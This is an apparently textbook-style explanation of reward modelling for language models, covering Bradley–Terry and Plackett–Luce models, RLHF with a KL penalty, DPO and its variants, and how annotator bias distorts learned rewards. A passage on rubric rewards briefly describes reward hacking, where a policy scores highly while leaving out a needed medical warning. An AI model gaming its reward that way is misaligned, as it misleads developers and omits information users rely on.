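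The training program passes the push back through the network to the parameters, which also affect the scores of responses outside the comparison. If annotators prefer an answer with a warning in one comparison, answers with similar warnings may score higher on prompts that nobody has judged. A developer needs this generalisation because the policy will write responses that appear in no comparison. But reward modelling, like cloning, can generalise from the wrong feature.

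### The network

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. The original last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every possible next token. The developer replaces it with a linear layer that turns the final state into one number, the score, after the network reads the prompt and response once. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, such networks range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally do better on new data.

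The reward model can be smaller than the policy it trains. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used a reward model of six billion parameters for policies of up to 175 billion. The smaller model saved computing power, and training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores, so they shifted the scores to make the annotators' own demonstrations average zero.

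### Rankings

Ouyang and his co-authors asked each annotator to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together stopped the overfitting. It also took less computation, since the network had to read each response only once.

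The Plackett–Luce model treats the ranking as a whole. An annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to exp(*r*). For the order *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₖ the probability is

P(*y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₖ) = ∏ᵢ exp(*r*(*y*ᵢ)) / (exp(*r*(*y*ᵢ)) + … + exp(*r*(*y*ₖ))).

With two responses, this ranking model is the Bradley–Terry model. It also follows from adding the same Gumbel noise to the scores, with one draw per response, and sorting the responses by the resulting perceived values. For three responses scoring 1, 0.5 and 0, the probability of picking the first is 0.51, and the probability of then picking the second over the third is 0.62. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.32 for the full order.

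Splitting the ranking into three pairs and multiplying their probabilities gives 0.28. The figures differ because the pairwise calculation assumes that noise is drawn independently for each pair, so it assigns some probability to circular answers, which a ranking cannot contain. When a user picks one favourite out of four images, the first factor of the Plackett–Luce formula gives the probability of that choice, without any assumption about how the user would rank the rest.

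### Training the policy on the score

Once the reward model is fitted, the developer looks for the policy that maximises

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base),

where E is the average over responses that π writes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(*y* | *x*)/π_base(*y* | *x*)) over the same responses. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π favours responses that the base policy would seldom write. A larger β makes the penalty weaker. Most papers use β for the weight on the penalty itself, which is 1/β here.

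This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine into one:

(1/β) E[log(π_base(*y* | *x*) exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / π(*y* | *x*))].

Now define a policy

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π_base(*y* | *x*) exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective becomes (1/β)(log *Z*(*x*) − KL(π ‖ π\*)). The developer cannot affect *Z*(*x*) by changing π, and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π\*. Optimisation thus multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by the exponential of its reward. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves π\* unchanged, so it does no harm that comparisons leave this constant open.

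Nobody can compute π\* directly for a language model, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response. The training program therefore approaches it step by step. It subtracts (1/β) log(π/π_base) from the score of each response the policy generates, then makes responses with high adjusted scores more probable. Early work usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy moves in one update. PPO commonly uses four networks: the policy, the base policy, the reward model and a "value" network that predicts the eventual reward of an unfinished response.

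Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. A later section describes what happens when the penalty is too weak to do the latter.

### How the result differs from cloning

Suppose annotators who see answers A and B choose A 70 per cent of the time. Each choice of A pushes the score gap up by 1 − σ, and each choice of B pushes it down by σ. The pushes balance when 0.7(1 − σ) = 0.3σ, which means σ = 0.7 and a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. In the optimised policy, the odds of A against B are the base policy's odds multiplied by (0.7/0.3)^β:

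| Base policy, A/B | After optimisation with β = 1 | After optimisation with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 70/30 | 98.6/1.4 |
| 10/90 | 21/79 | 88.5/11.5 |

From a uniform base policy, β = 1 gives the same 70/30 split that cloning would have learned if 70 per cent of annotators had written A. With β = 5, the policy gives the majority's answer 98.6 per cent of the time, and the penalty keeps it from reaching 100 per cent. If B's score is zero, always answering A would get a reward of 0.847 minus a penalty of 0.139, or about 0.708, while the 98.6/1.4 policy gets 0.711 after its penalty.

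If 70 per cent of annotators choose the correct answer about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, setting β = 5 cuts the error rate from 30 to 1.4 per cent. But if 70 per cent choose the wrong answer, the same setting makes the policy wrong 98.6 per cent of the time.

A developer could also sharpen a clone by raising its probabilities to the fifth power and rescaling them, which many programs offer as a "temperature" setting. In this two-answer example, the result would be identical. Comparisons have a clearer advantage when the same answer can be written in many ways. In the earlier example, a fifth of annotators wrote "No" and the rest spread their explanations over a thousand phrasings. Suppose four in five annotators pick the explanation when shown "No" beside any one of them. Every explanation then scores log 4, or 1.39, more than "No", however many phrasings there are. Optimising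 the clone against this reward with β = 1 raises the share of explanations from 80 to 94 per cent.

### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the solution for π\* can be turned round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = (1/β) log(π\*(*y* | *x*)/π_base(*y* | *x*)) + (1/β) log *Z*(*x*).

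The last term was the obstacle, because nobody can compute *Z*(*x*). But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and the term is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the loss for a comparison gives

−log σ((1/β) log(π(*y*₊ | *x*)/π_base(*y*₊ | *x*)) − (1/β) log(π(*y*₋ | *x*)/π_base(*y*₋ | *x*))).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on this loss, using the policy's probabilities relative to the base policy's as the reward. Each update makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks the wrong way. Rafailov and his co-authors found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

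In the 70/30 example with β = 5 and a uniform base policy, the loss is lowest when one fifth of the log odds equals 0.85. This gives odds of about 69 to 1, the same 98.6/1.4 policy as before. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can represent any reward function in this way, up to a constant for each prompt that makes no difference. In theory, then, DPO solves the same problem as RLHF.

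DPO saves a good deal of work because it uses no reward network or value network and does not require generating text from the policy during training. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text and at least as well at writing summaries and single replies. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as its main advantages.

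But a separate reward model can score responses that nobody has compared, whereas basic DPO learns only from the recorded pairs. If those pairs contain only short answers, DPO gives the policy no direct signal about long ones. With a reward model, the policy can generate a long answer and receive a score. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a theorem by Song and others that makes this difference precise. To guarantee the best policy, methods that learn from a fixed set of pairs need data that cover the responses of every candidate policy, while methods that sample from the policy during training need data that cover only those of the best one. Raheja and Pochhi think this explains why PPO has outperformed DPO where the comparisons lacked variety. The advantage presumably depends on how accurately the reward model scores responses unlike those it was trained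 on.

DPO also controls the policy less directly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less probable. If training reduces the chosen response's probability from 0.010 to 0.005 and the rejected one's from 0.010 to 0.001, the loss falls, but 0.014 of probability has moved to other responses, which may be worse than either. Unanimous choices cause a related problem. If every annotator picked A over B, the loss keeps falling as the probability of B approaches zero, whatever the value of β. A reward model's score gap would also keep growing on such data, but the developer can stop training the reward model and then apply the KL penalty to a finite reward.

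Several variants address these weaknesses. Identity preference optimisation replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a fixed target gap, so unanimous data do not push the gap to infinity. Iterative DPO samples new responses from the current policy, collects preferences between them and trains again, which brings back much of the sampling that DPO avoided. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation uses responses labelled individually as "good" or "bad", so it does not need pairs.

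### From backflips to chatbots

RLHF in roughly its present form began with simulated robots and video games. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which showed better behaviour. They used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward network to the answers, and trained a second network to maximise the reward the first predicted. They asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people gave them more consistently.

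On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, which the experimenters knew but hid from the program. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the results varied. The program beat ordinary reinforcement learning on a racing game but failed to get past the first level of Qbert. On a task with no known reward, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. A person can recognise a backflip but could hardly demonstrate one with the robot's joints or define it in a formula.

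People had to keep making comparisons as the policy changed. When the experimenters collected comparisons only at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

Stiennon and his co-authors applied the method to summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion site. In an earlier project, the model's summaries had pleased the annotators but not the researchers. This time the researchers trained the annotators closely, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored how often the annotators agreed with them. Annotators agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

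A model of 1.3 billion parameters, trained using 64,832 comparisons, wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a cloned model ten times as large, the figure was 43 per cent. Part of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Among models of 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the difference between human feedback and cloning. After correction for length, people still preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the human ones about 65 per cent of the time.

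InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever customers typed. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. PPO then optimised the model on a further 31,000 prompts without human labels. Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, even when GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. Training GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations had already improved it considerably before PPO improved it further, so the comparisons account for only part of the gain.

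The reward model correctly predicted only 72.4 per cent of the choices made by annotators whose data it had trained on, and 69.6 per cent of those made by other annotators. But the annotators agreed with each other just 72.6 per cent of the time, so the model predicted an annotator's choices almost as well as another annotator could. Ouyang and colleagues stressed that they had fitted the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, not "human values" in general.

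### What human comparisons do now

By 2026, human comparisons were one of several sources of reward. Another was automatic checking of mathematics and code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that such checks don't settle what else to reward, such as style or answer length, or by how much. There is also no program that can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

For tasks like that, many researchers now use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might give three points for mentioning blood pressure, one for suggesting a pharmacist and one for staying under 150 words. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. Developers can read exactly what is being rewarded, which they can't do with a single learned score, but the result depends heavily on the model's judgments.

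Language models can also replace the annotators. They compare two responses according to written instructions, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices with the same Bradley–Terry loss. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes reward models as converting "human or AI preference signals" into scores. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score each response against a rubric, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the median score on each criterion. Nobody compares responses in this method, but people still influence the reward through the wording of the rubric and any human data that shaped the larger models.

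The reward model itself may now write text. *RRC* (2026) divides current reward models into those that output a number directly and generative ones, which produce a written judgement, often after some reasoning. A generative model can spend more computation on a hard case, and *RRC* found that letting it do so improved the policy trained on its verdicts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists results for two models of 27 billion parameters from the developer DeepSeek, one of each kind. The figures are percentages on tests of reward models:

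| Test | Score only (Bradley–Terry) | Written judgement |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.9 |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 |

RewardBench is the least trustworthy of the four because its test material is known to have turned up in training data. Without it, the averages are 64.3 and 64.5. The older design did better at predicting human preferences, and it needs only one reading of each response. These results are not evidence that written reasoning has made the plain score obsolete.

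Recorded preferences also help train newer kinds of reward model. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to judge two responses by it. It rewards both models when the verdict matches the recorded preference. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which works with images as well as text, generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair and checks whether each one supports the recorded choice.

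*CDRRM* (2026) favours rubrics, arguing that a Bradley–Terry score is a black box and so invites reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. A written criterion is easier to inspect. But if the rubric writer is rewarded for agreeing with annotators who missed the warning in the third paragraph, it can learn to write "the answer should be brief", and the policy will still leave the warning out.

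Researchers often still use comparisons when they have no human annotators. *MatrixReward* (2026) computes rewards by comparing a policy's responses with each other on each criterion of a rubric. It averaged 63.0 on four tests of open-ended writing and conversation, 6.9 points more than DAPO, a method that scored each response by itself. Language models judge those tests, so the result is evidence of agreement with such judges and only indirect evidence of what people prefer.

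These research papers do not establish how much of the reward used to train a leading commercial model comes from people. Developers also use comparisons to evaluate finished models, whatever rewards were used to train them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a developer's technical report, reports wins, losses and ties for DeepSeek's model against Gemini 3.1 Pro on several kinds of Chinese writing. On 527 prompts that asked for a report, DeepSeek's model won 350 times, lost 162 and tied 15.

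## What the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and what it recovers when it is wrong

The formula σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)) rests on several assumptions about how people choose. Each assumption can fail even when one careful annotator makes all the comparisons, so for now we assume a single careful annotator. Later sections cover disagreement between annotators, which causes further problems.

### Odds that multiply

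Each response has one score, so the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Each gap is the logarithm of the odds, so adding gaps multiplies the odds. If the annotator prefers A to B 70 per cent of the time, and B to C equally often, the odds are 7 to 3 in both cases. The odds of A against C must then be 49 to 9, so she must prefer A to C 84.5 per cent of the time.

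The Bradley–Terry model assumes much more than consistency in the everyday sense. Suppose a rater prefers A to B 70 per cent of the time, and B to C 70 per cent of the time. Most people would call her consistent if she usually preferred A to C. A stricter rule would require her to prefer A to C at least 70 per cent of the time. The only rate the Bradley–Terry model allows is 84.5 per cent. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and the model has to describe all of them using just the nine gaps between successive scores.

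The model does worst on cycles, such as the one with the boxes of Christmas ornaments. Suppose the annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. The best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair. Her choices follow a regular pattern, but the fitted scores are the same as if she had been tossing a coin. (Majority votes can produce cycles even when no voter has one, as a later section explains.)

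### The same noise for every pair

The model also assumes that only the gap in reward matters, so judgements are equally noisy for every pair. But some pairs are much easier to compare than others. Suppose an annotator compares two copies of a condolence letter, one with a spelling mistake, and picks the correct copy 99 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of 4.6. A third letter, in a quite different style, appeals to her exactly as much as the correct copy, so she picks each of those two half the time. The model then predicts that she will pick the third letter over the misspelt one 99 per cent of the time. She would more likely pick it only slightly more than half the time, because one spelling mistake rarely settles a choice between two very different letters.

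When some comparisons are noisier than others, the model can even rank the responses in the wrong order. Suppose A is a long answer about ibuprofen, B is a short one, and C is the same short answer with an obvious error. The annotator thinks A is the best, but finds it hard to compare with a short answer. She prefers A to B 55 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent and B to C 95 per cent, so her order is A, B, C. But if she judges each pair equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.06 for A, 1.43 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B first and predicts that she will prefer it to A 59 per cent of the time.

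This happens because the fitted scores rank responses by average win rate when every pair gets the same number of comparisons. B wins 70 per cent of its comparisons because it beats C so often, while A wins only 57.5 per cent.

### Red buses, blue buses and paraphrases

In a standard example from economics, a commuter likes her car and the red bus equally, and takes each on half of her working days. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. With more than two options, the model makes the probability of each one proportional to exp(*r*). The car, the red bus and the blue bus all have the same score, so the model predicts that she will take each on a third of her working days. But the new colour gives her no reason to drive less, so she will presumably still drive half the time and take each colour of bus a quarter of the time.

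The prediction fails because the model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. This property follows from drawing noise independently for each option. On a day when the commuter doesn't want to take the bus, she doesn't want to take one of either colour, but the model draws the noise for each colour separately.

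The Bradley–Terry model implies that the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on what other responses are available. This is false when one of the others is a paraphrase. If annotators are choosing between "Ask your pharmacist first" and "Yes, for a few days", adding "Check with your pharmacist first" would draw choices mainly from the first response and so lower its odds against the second. The false prediction does no harm as long as annotators see only two responses at a time, but it starts to matter when the interface shows more.

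Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied brief answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also played the annotators, instructed to want a brief answer 30 per cent of the time and to want to learn more otherwise. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs. Xu and colleagues then trained it on sets of four answers, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time, but the reward model now favoured GPT-3.5 and did worse than chance.

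The three GPT-4 answers split 70 per cent between them, about 23 per cent each, while the only brief answer got 30 per cent. These figures came from two kinds of simulated annotator, but one person who wanted a brief answer on three days out of ten would produce the same figures.

Splitting each choice into pairs does not help, because a chosen brief answer beats three informative ones, while a chosen informative answer beats only one brief one. If brief answers are chosen 30 times out of 100, they therefore win 90 of these pairings and lose 70. A complete ranking avoids the problem if the annotator puts all the answers of the kind she wants at the top, because it then gives three pairings between brief and informative answers whichever kind she wants. The annotators for InstructGPT ranked every response they saw, but people who pick one favourite image out of four do not give a complete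 ranking.

Some training methods can produce a policy that favours the less popular idea, even when trained on pairs. Xu and colleagues analyse methods that use the policy's log-probability as the reward. Unlike DPO, these methods do not divide the policy's probability by the base policy's. Suppose 60 per cent of choices favour an idea that can be phrased in ten ways, and 40 per cent favour another that can be phrased in a hundred. Fitting the pairs makes each phrasing of the first idea one and a half times as probable as each phrasing of the second. The total probabilities of the two ideas are then in the ratio 15 to 100, so the policy expresses the more popular idea only 13 per cent of the time.

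### Decoys

An added option can take choices from a similar one, as a second bus takes passengers from the first, but it can also make people choose the similar one more often. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example. When people are offered a trip to Paris or a trip to London, both with free coffee, 70 per cent choose Paris and 30 per cent choose London. When a trip to London without coffee is added, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40 per cent. Psychologists call the added trip a decoy.

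Changing the noise distribution can't fix this. In any random utility model, including Thurstone's, a new option can take choices away from existing options but can't make any of them more likely to be chosen, because it doesn't raise their value. De Peuter and his co-authors would instead model the comparison itself. In the theory they build on, people are unsure how much each option is worth to them and use comparisons between features as evidence. London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, which counts in favour of London with coffee, while Paris isn't clearly better than either.

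Experimenters have found effects of this kind, which they call context effects, in choices between gambles, in choices between goods with several features and in judgements of what people see, as well as in jays and honeybees. De Peuter and colleagues compared the Bradley–Terry model with four models that allow for context, on four sets of human choices. Three of the four fitted every set better. The fourth, which assumes that people attend only to the features that vary most among the options, did no better than Bradley–Terry. The figures are losses of the kind used to fit reward models, so lower is better:

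| What people chose between | Options shown | Bradley–Terry | Best model with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 573 | 536 |
| Voting districts, for compactness | 2 | 3,432 | 3,276 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 6 | 7,414 | 7,290 |
| Rental properties, for value | 3 | 103,669 | 99,147 |

The improvements range from about 2 to 6 per cent. The hotel and property choices came from experiments whose options were designed to provoke context effects. The voting-district result is the most relevant to reward modelling because it comes from pairs, though none of the four datasets involved choosing between pieces of text. The tests also appear to have scored options with simple weighted sums of their features, so part of the gain may come from the other models' extra flexibility, which a neural network already has.

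### What a correct model leaves open

Suppose the annotator chooses exactly according to the model and judges every pair of responses to each prompt an unlimited number of times. The developer then knows every win rate, and hence every gap, but still cannot identify two things.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater's choices don't determine the constant added to all the rewards for a prompt. They also don't determine how much of the gap between two rewards comes from the strength of her preference and how much from η, the sharpness of her choices. For example, she picks A over B 73 per cent of the time if A is worth 2 more to her than B and η = 0.5, but also if A is worth 0.5 more and η = 2.

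When the developer optimises a policy against the learned reward, the constant has no effect, as the solution for π\* showed. If η is the same everywhere, it isn't a problem either, because the policy depends only on the product of β and η, and the developer can adjust β until the results look right. But the person making the choices may be careful with medical questions and careless with poems. The learned reward gaps are then larger for medical answers, and optimisation pushes harder on them, even if that person cares just as much about the poems.

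*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out when ambiguity in a learned reward matters for an agent that takes a series of actions and may earn a reward at each step. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in that use.

Noisy comparisons of complete series of actions, with a known level of noise, do not determine the reward for anything that could not have happened in the setting where the data came from. They also do not fully determine how the reward is spread over the steps, which can vary only in ways that change the total for every complete series by the same constant. In a language model, for example, the reward for an answer could all arrive at the last word or come sentence by sentence. Neither ambiguity changes which policies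 are best in the original setting. If the developer moves the agent to a new setting where other things can happen, the undetermined rewards for those things may change which policies are best.

An annotator who always chose the better option, however small the difference, would reveal only the order of the options. The order is not enough to choose between actions with uncertain results. For example, scores of 10, 8 and 0 rank three outcomes in the same order as scores of 10, 2 and 0. An even chance of the best or worst outcome averages 5 under both sets, which is worse than a certain middle outcome under the first set but better under the second. Noisy choices can also reveal the size of the gaps between scores, as on Thurstone's scale, but Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the precise form of the noise, and many other kinds of noise would not reveal them.

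### The closest model that fits

These theorems assume that people choose as the model says. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start instead from the comparisons themselves, and ask when any set of scores could reproduce them. Let P(*y*, *y*′) be the probability that a record in the data shows *y* chosen and *y*′ rejected, for a given prompt. Scores exist if and only if there is a positive number *h* for each response such that, for every pair that was compared,

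P(*y*, *y*′) / P(*y*′, *y*) = *h*(*y*) / *h*(*y*′).

The score is then log *h*. We can also check the condition by multiplying the odds around any closed loop of compared responses. The product must be 1, because the *h*'s cancel when the odds are written as ratios. If the annotator prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70 per cent of the time, the product around the loop from A to B to C and back to A is 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, so no scores fit exactly.

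One way of collecting data always satisfies the condition. Suppose the developer draws the "chosen" response from a good source, which writes *y* with probability *p*₊(*y*), and independently draws the "rejected" one from a bad source, which writes it with probability *p*₋(*y*). Then P(*y*, *y*′) = *p*₊(*y*)*p*₋(*y*′), and

P(*y*, *y*′) / P(*y*′, *y*) = [*p*₊(*y*)/*p*₋(*y*)] / [*p*₊(*y*′)/*p*₋(*y*′)].

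This has the required form, with *h* = *p*₊/*p*₋. A response that the good source produces 6 per cent of the time and the bad source 2 per cent of the time scores log 3, or 1.10. Conversely, Pukdee and colleagues prove that any preferences that fit a Bradley–Terry model could have come from two such sources.

Even with a perfect fit of this kind, the scores measure how typical a response is of one source rather than the other, which isn't the same as quality. If the good source is a large model that often uses headings and the bad source is a small one that rarely does, headings will raise the score.

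Ordinary annotation has no such guarantee, because the annotator decides which of two given responses is chosen. Pukdee et al. also advise caution when someone produces the chosen response by editing the rejected one, since the two are then far from independent. Dependence is only a warning sign, because dependent pairs can still happen to fit.

When no scores fit exactly, training finds the closest ones. To see why, take a pair in which the annotator prefers *y* with probability ω, and let *p* be the model's prediction. The average loss on that pair is

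−ω log *p* − (1 − ω) log(1 − *p*) = H(ω) + KL(ω ‖ *p*).

H(ω) measures how unpredictable her choice is, and KL(ω ‖ *p*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her probabilities and the model's. The scores affect only the second term. The total loss weights each pair by how often it was compared, so minimising it minimises the average divergence with the same weights.

The weights matter a good deal. For the annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and A to C 70 per cent of the time each, the fitted model makes these predictions, with the remaining comparisons split equally between the other two pairs:

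| Share of comparisons between A and C | Predicted: A over B, and B over C | Predicted: A over C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 84.5% |
| One third | 64% | 76% |
| Four fifths | 61% | 71% |

Her preferences are the same in every row. The scores differ only because the developer showed her different pairs. Adding near-copies of a response also changes the weights, which is one reason *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) looks for methods whose rewards stay the same when copies are added. A later section covers these methods.

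Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem with artificial choices. They took preferences that fit a Bradley–Terry model and distorted them so that the model no longer fit but the closest set of scores stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to that set in both cases. The average error in predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the distorted ones. More data would not remove most of the second error, because even the closest set of scores cannot reproduce the distorted preferences.

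### Margin and connectivity

With limited data, even a correct model yields only estimates of the scores. Whether these estimates put two responses in the right order depends partly on the margin, which is the gap between their true scores. An error of 1 in the estimated gap can reverse the order if the true gap is 0.1, but not if it is 2. Pukdee and his co-authors tested this effect by spacing the true scores of 16 items evenly without changing their order. With few comparisons, a network trained on choices based on the evenly spaced scores ordered the items much more accurately than one trained on choices based on the original scores. The advantage shrank as the data grew.

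The other factor, connectivity, depends on which pairs the annotator compares. Suppose A and B are short answers, C and D are long ones, and she only compares short with short and long with long. If the scores 1, 0, 1 and 0 fit her choices perfectly, so do 1, 0, 11 and 10, and so do 1, 0, −9 and −10. More comparisons of the same kind could not show whether she likes long answers better than short ones. The constant for each prompt is undetermined for the same reason, because annotators do not compare answers to different prompts.

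To measure this, Pukdee and his co-authors consider two candidate scoring functions, *f* and *g*. They take the average squared difference between the gaps that *f* and *g* predict for the pairs people compared, and divide it by the variance of *f* − *g* over the responses the developer will test the model on. The connectivity λ is the lowest value of this ratio across all choices of *f* and *g*. In the example, adding 10 to both long answers changes no gap within either group, so λ is zero.

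Comparing B with C would join the groups. If each of the pairs A–B, B–C and C–D gets a third of the comparisons, and the test covers all four responses equally, λ is 0.78. If only one comparison in a hundred is between B and C, λ is 0.04. The bound on the squared error in the gaps is proportional to 1/λ, so it is about twenty times as high in the second case.

Margin and connectivity come together in a guarantee on how often the fitted model orders two test responses correctly. For any threshold *k*, and with high probability,

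accuracy ≥ P(true gap is at least *k*) − *D* × complexity / (*k*²λ),

where *D* is a constant. The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the network and shrinks as the number of comparisons rises. The guarantee requires that the network can represent the true scores.

In practice, a reward model generalises from the pairs that annotators compared, so it also scores groups that nobody has compared. This increases the connectivity by ruling out many of the candidates that would otherwise fit. But whether long answers score above short ones, which no annotator has judged, then depends on how the network generalises.

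Pukdee and his co-authors also tested real data. They fitted a scoring layer on top of a fixed language model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four collections. They tested all four versions on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, with another reward model supplying the correct answers:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
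| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two collections emphasise safety, so their pairs differ in ways that matter less for general instructions. SHP has smaller margins but did better, which fits the theory. The match is loose, though, because PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and was slightly more accurate, and UltraFeedback was tested on its own kind of data, which gave it an advantage. In the artificial experiments, too, low connectivity reliably came with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy.

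### When ranking is enough

For some uses of a reward model, the exact percentages hardly matter. A model that predicts 76 per cent where the truth is 70 still ranks the right answer higher, and the guarantee above covers only the order. If a program generates sixteen answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, any scores in the right order will pick the same answer.

The defence does need the order to be right, and the example of the long and short answers about ibuprofen shows that the fitted model can get the order wrong even when the annotator is consistent. Three conditions together ensure the right order. First, whenever the annotator usually prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C at least as reliably as she prefers A to B or B to C. Second, every pair is compared equally often. Third, the network can give each response its own score. The better response in any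 pair then has the higher average win rate, and the fitted model ranks it higher. The annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and A to C 70 per cent of the time meets the first condition, although her choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model.

With a KL penalty, the policy that RLHF produces depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Suppose three answers have equal probability under the base policy, and β = 5. If their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the optimised policy gives the best answer 99 per cent of the time. If the rewards are 2, 1.9 and 0, it gives the best answer 62 per cent of the time and the second-best nearly all the rest. Training also averages rewards over many prompts. If an update makes nine answers slightly better but removes the warning about kidneys from the tenth, whether the average reward goes up or down depends on the size of each change in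 reward.

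## When people choose wrongly or without the facts

So far, we have assumed that an annotator's choice reflects her values, with some random error. Real annotators also misread answers, guess at consequences and judge work they can only partly see. These mistakes tend to be systematic, so a reward model fitted to the choices learns the mistakes as preferences.

### Random mistakes and regular ones

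Most methods for inferring rewards assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(η*u*). Here *u* is the option's value to her, and a higher η means she more reliably picks the options she values most. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. When she makes a series of decisions, *u* is the total reward she can expect if she takes an action now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

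Such a person rarely makes large mistakes. With η = 1, she picks the worse of two options 27 per cent of the time if they differ by 1, 5 per cent if they differ by 3, and 0.7 per cent if they differ by 5. However small the difference, she picks the better option more than half the time.

A systematic error can break both rules. Suppose annotators compare a short answer about ibuprofen with a long one that includes a warning about kidneys. When they read both to the end, they choose the long answer 80 per cent of the time. But in 60 per cent of comparisons they stop before the third paragraph, and then they choose the long answer only 10 per cent of the time. Overall, it wins 38 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores the short answer 0.49 higher. If annotators had always read both answers fully, the model would have scored the long one 1.39 higher than the short one. More comparisons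 of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long a task will take, so she probably wanted to finish earlier than she did. But an observer who allows only for random error can't rule out that she overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later.

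### Many explanations for the same behaviour

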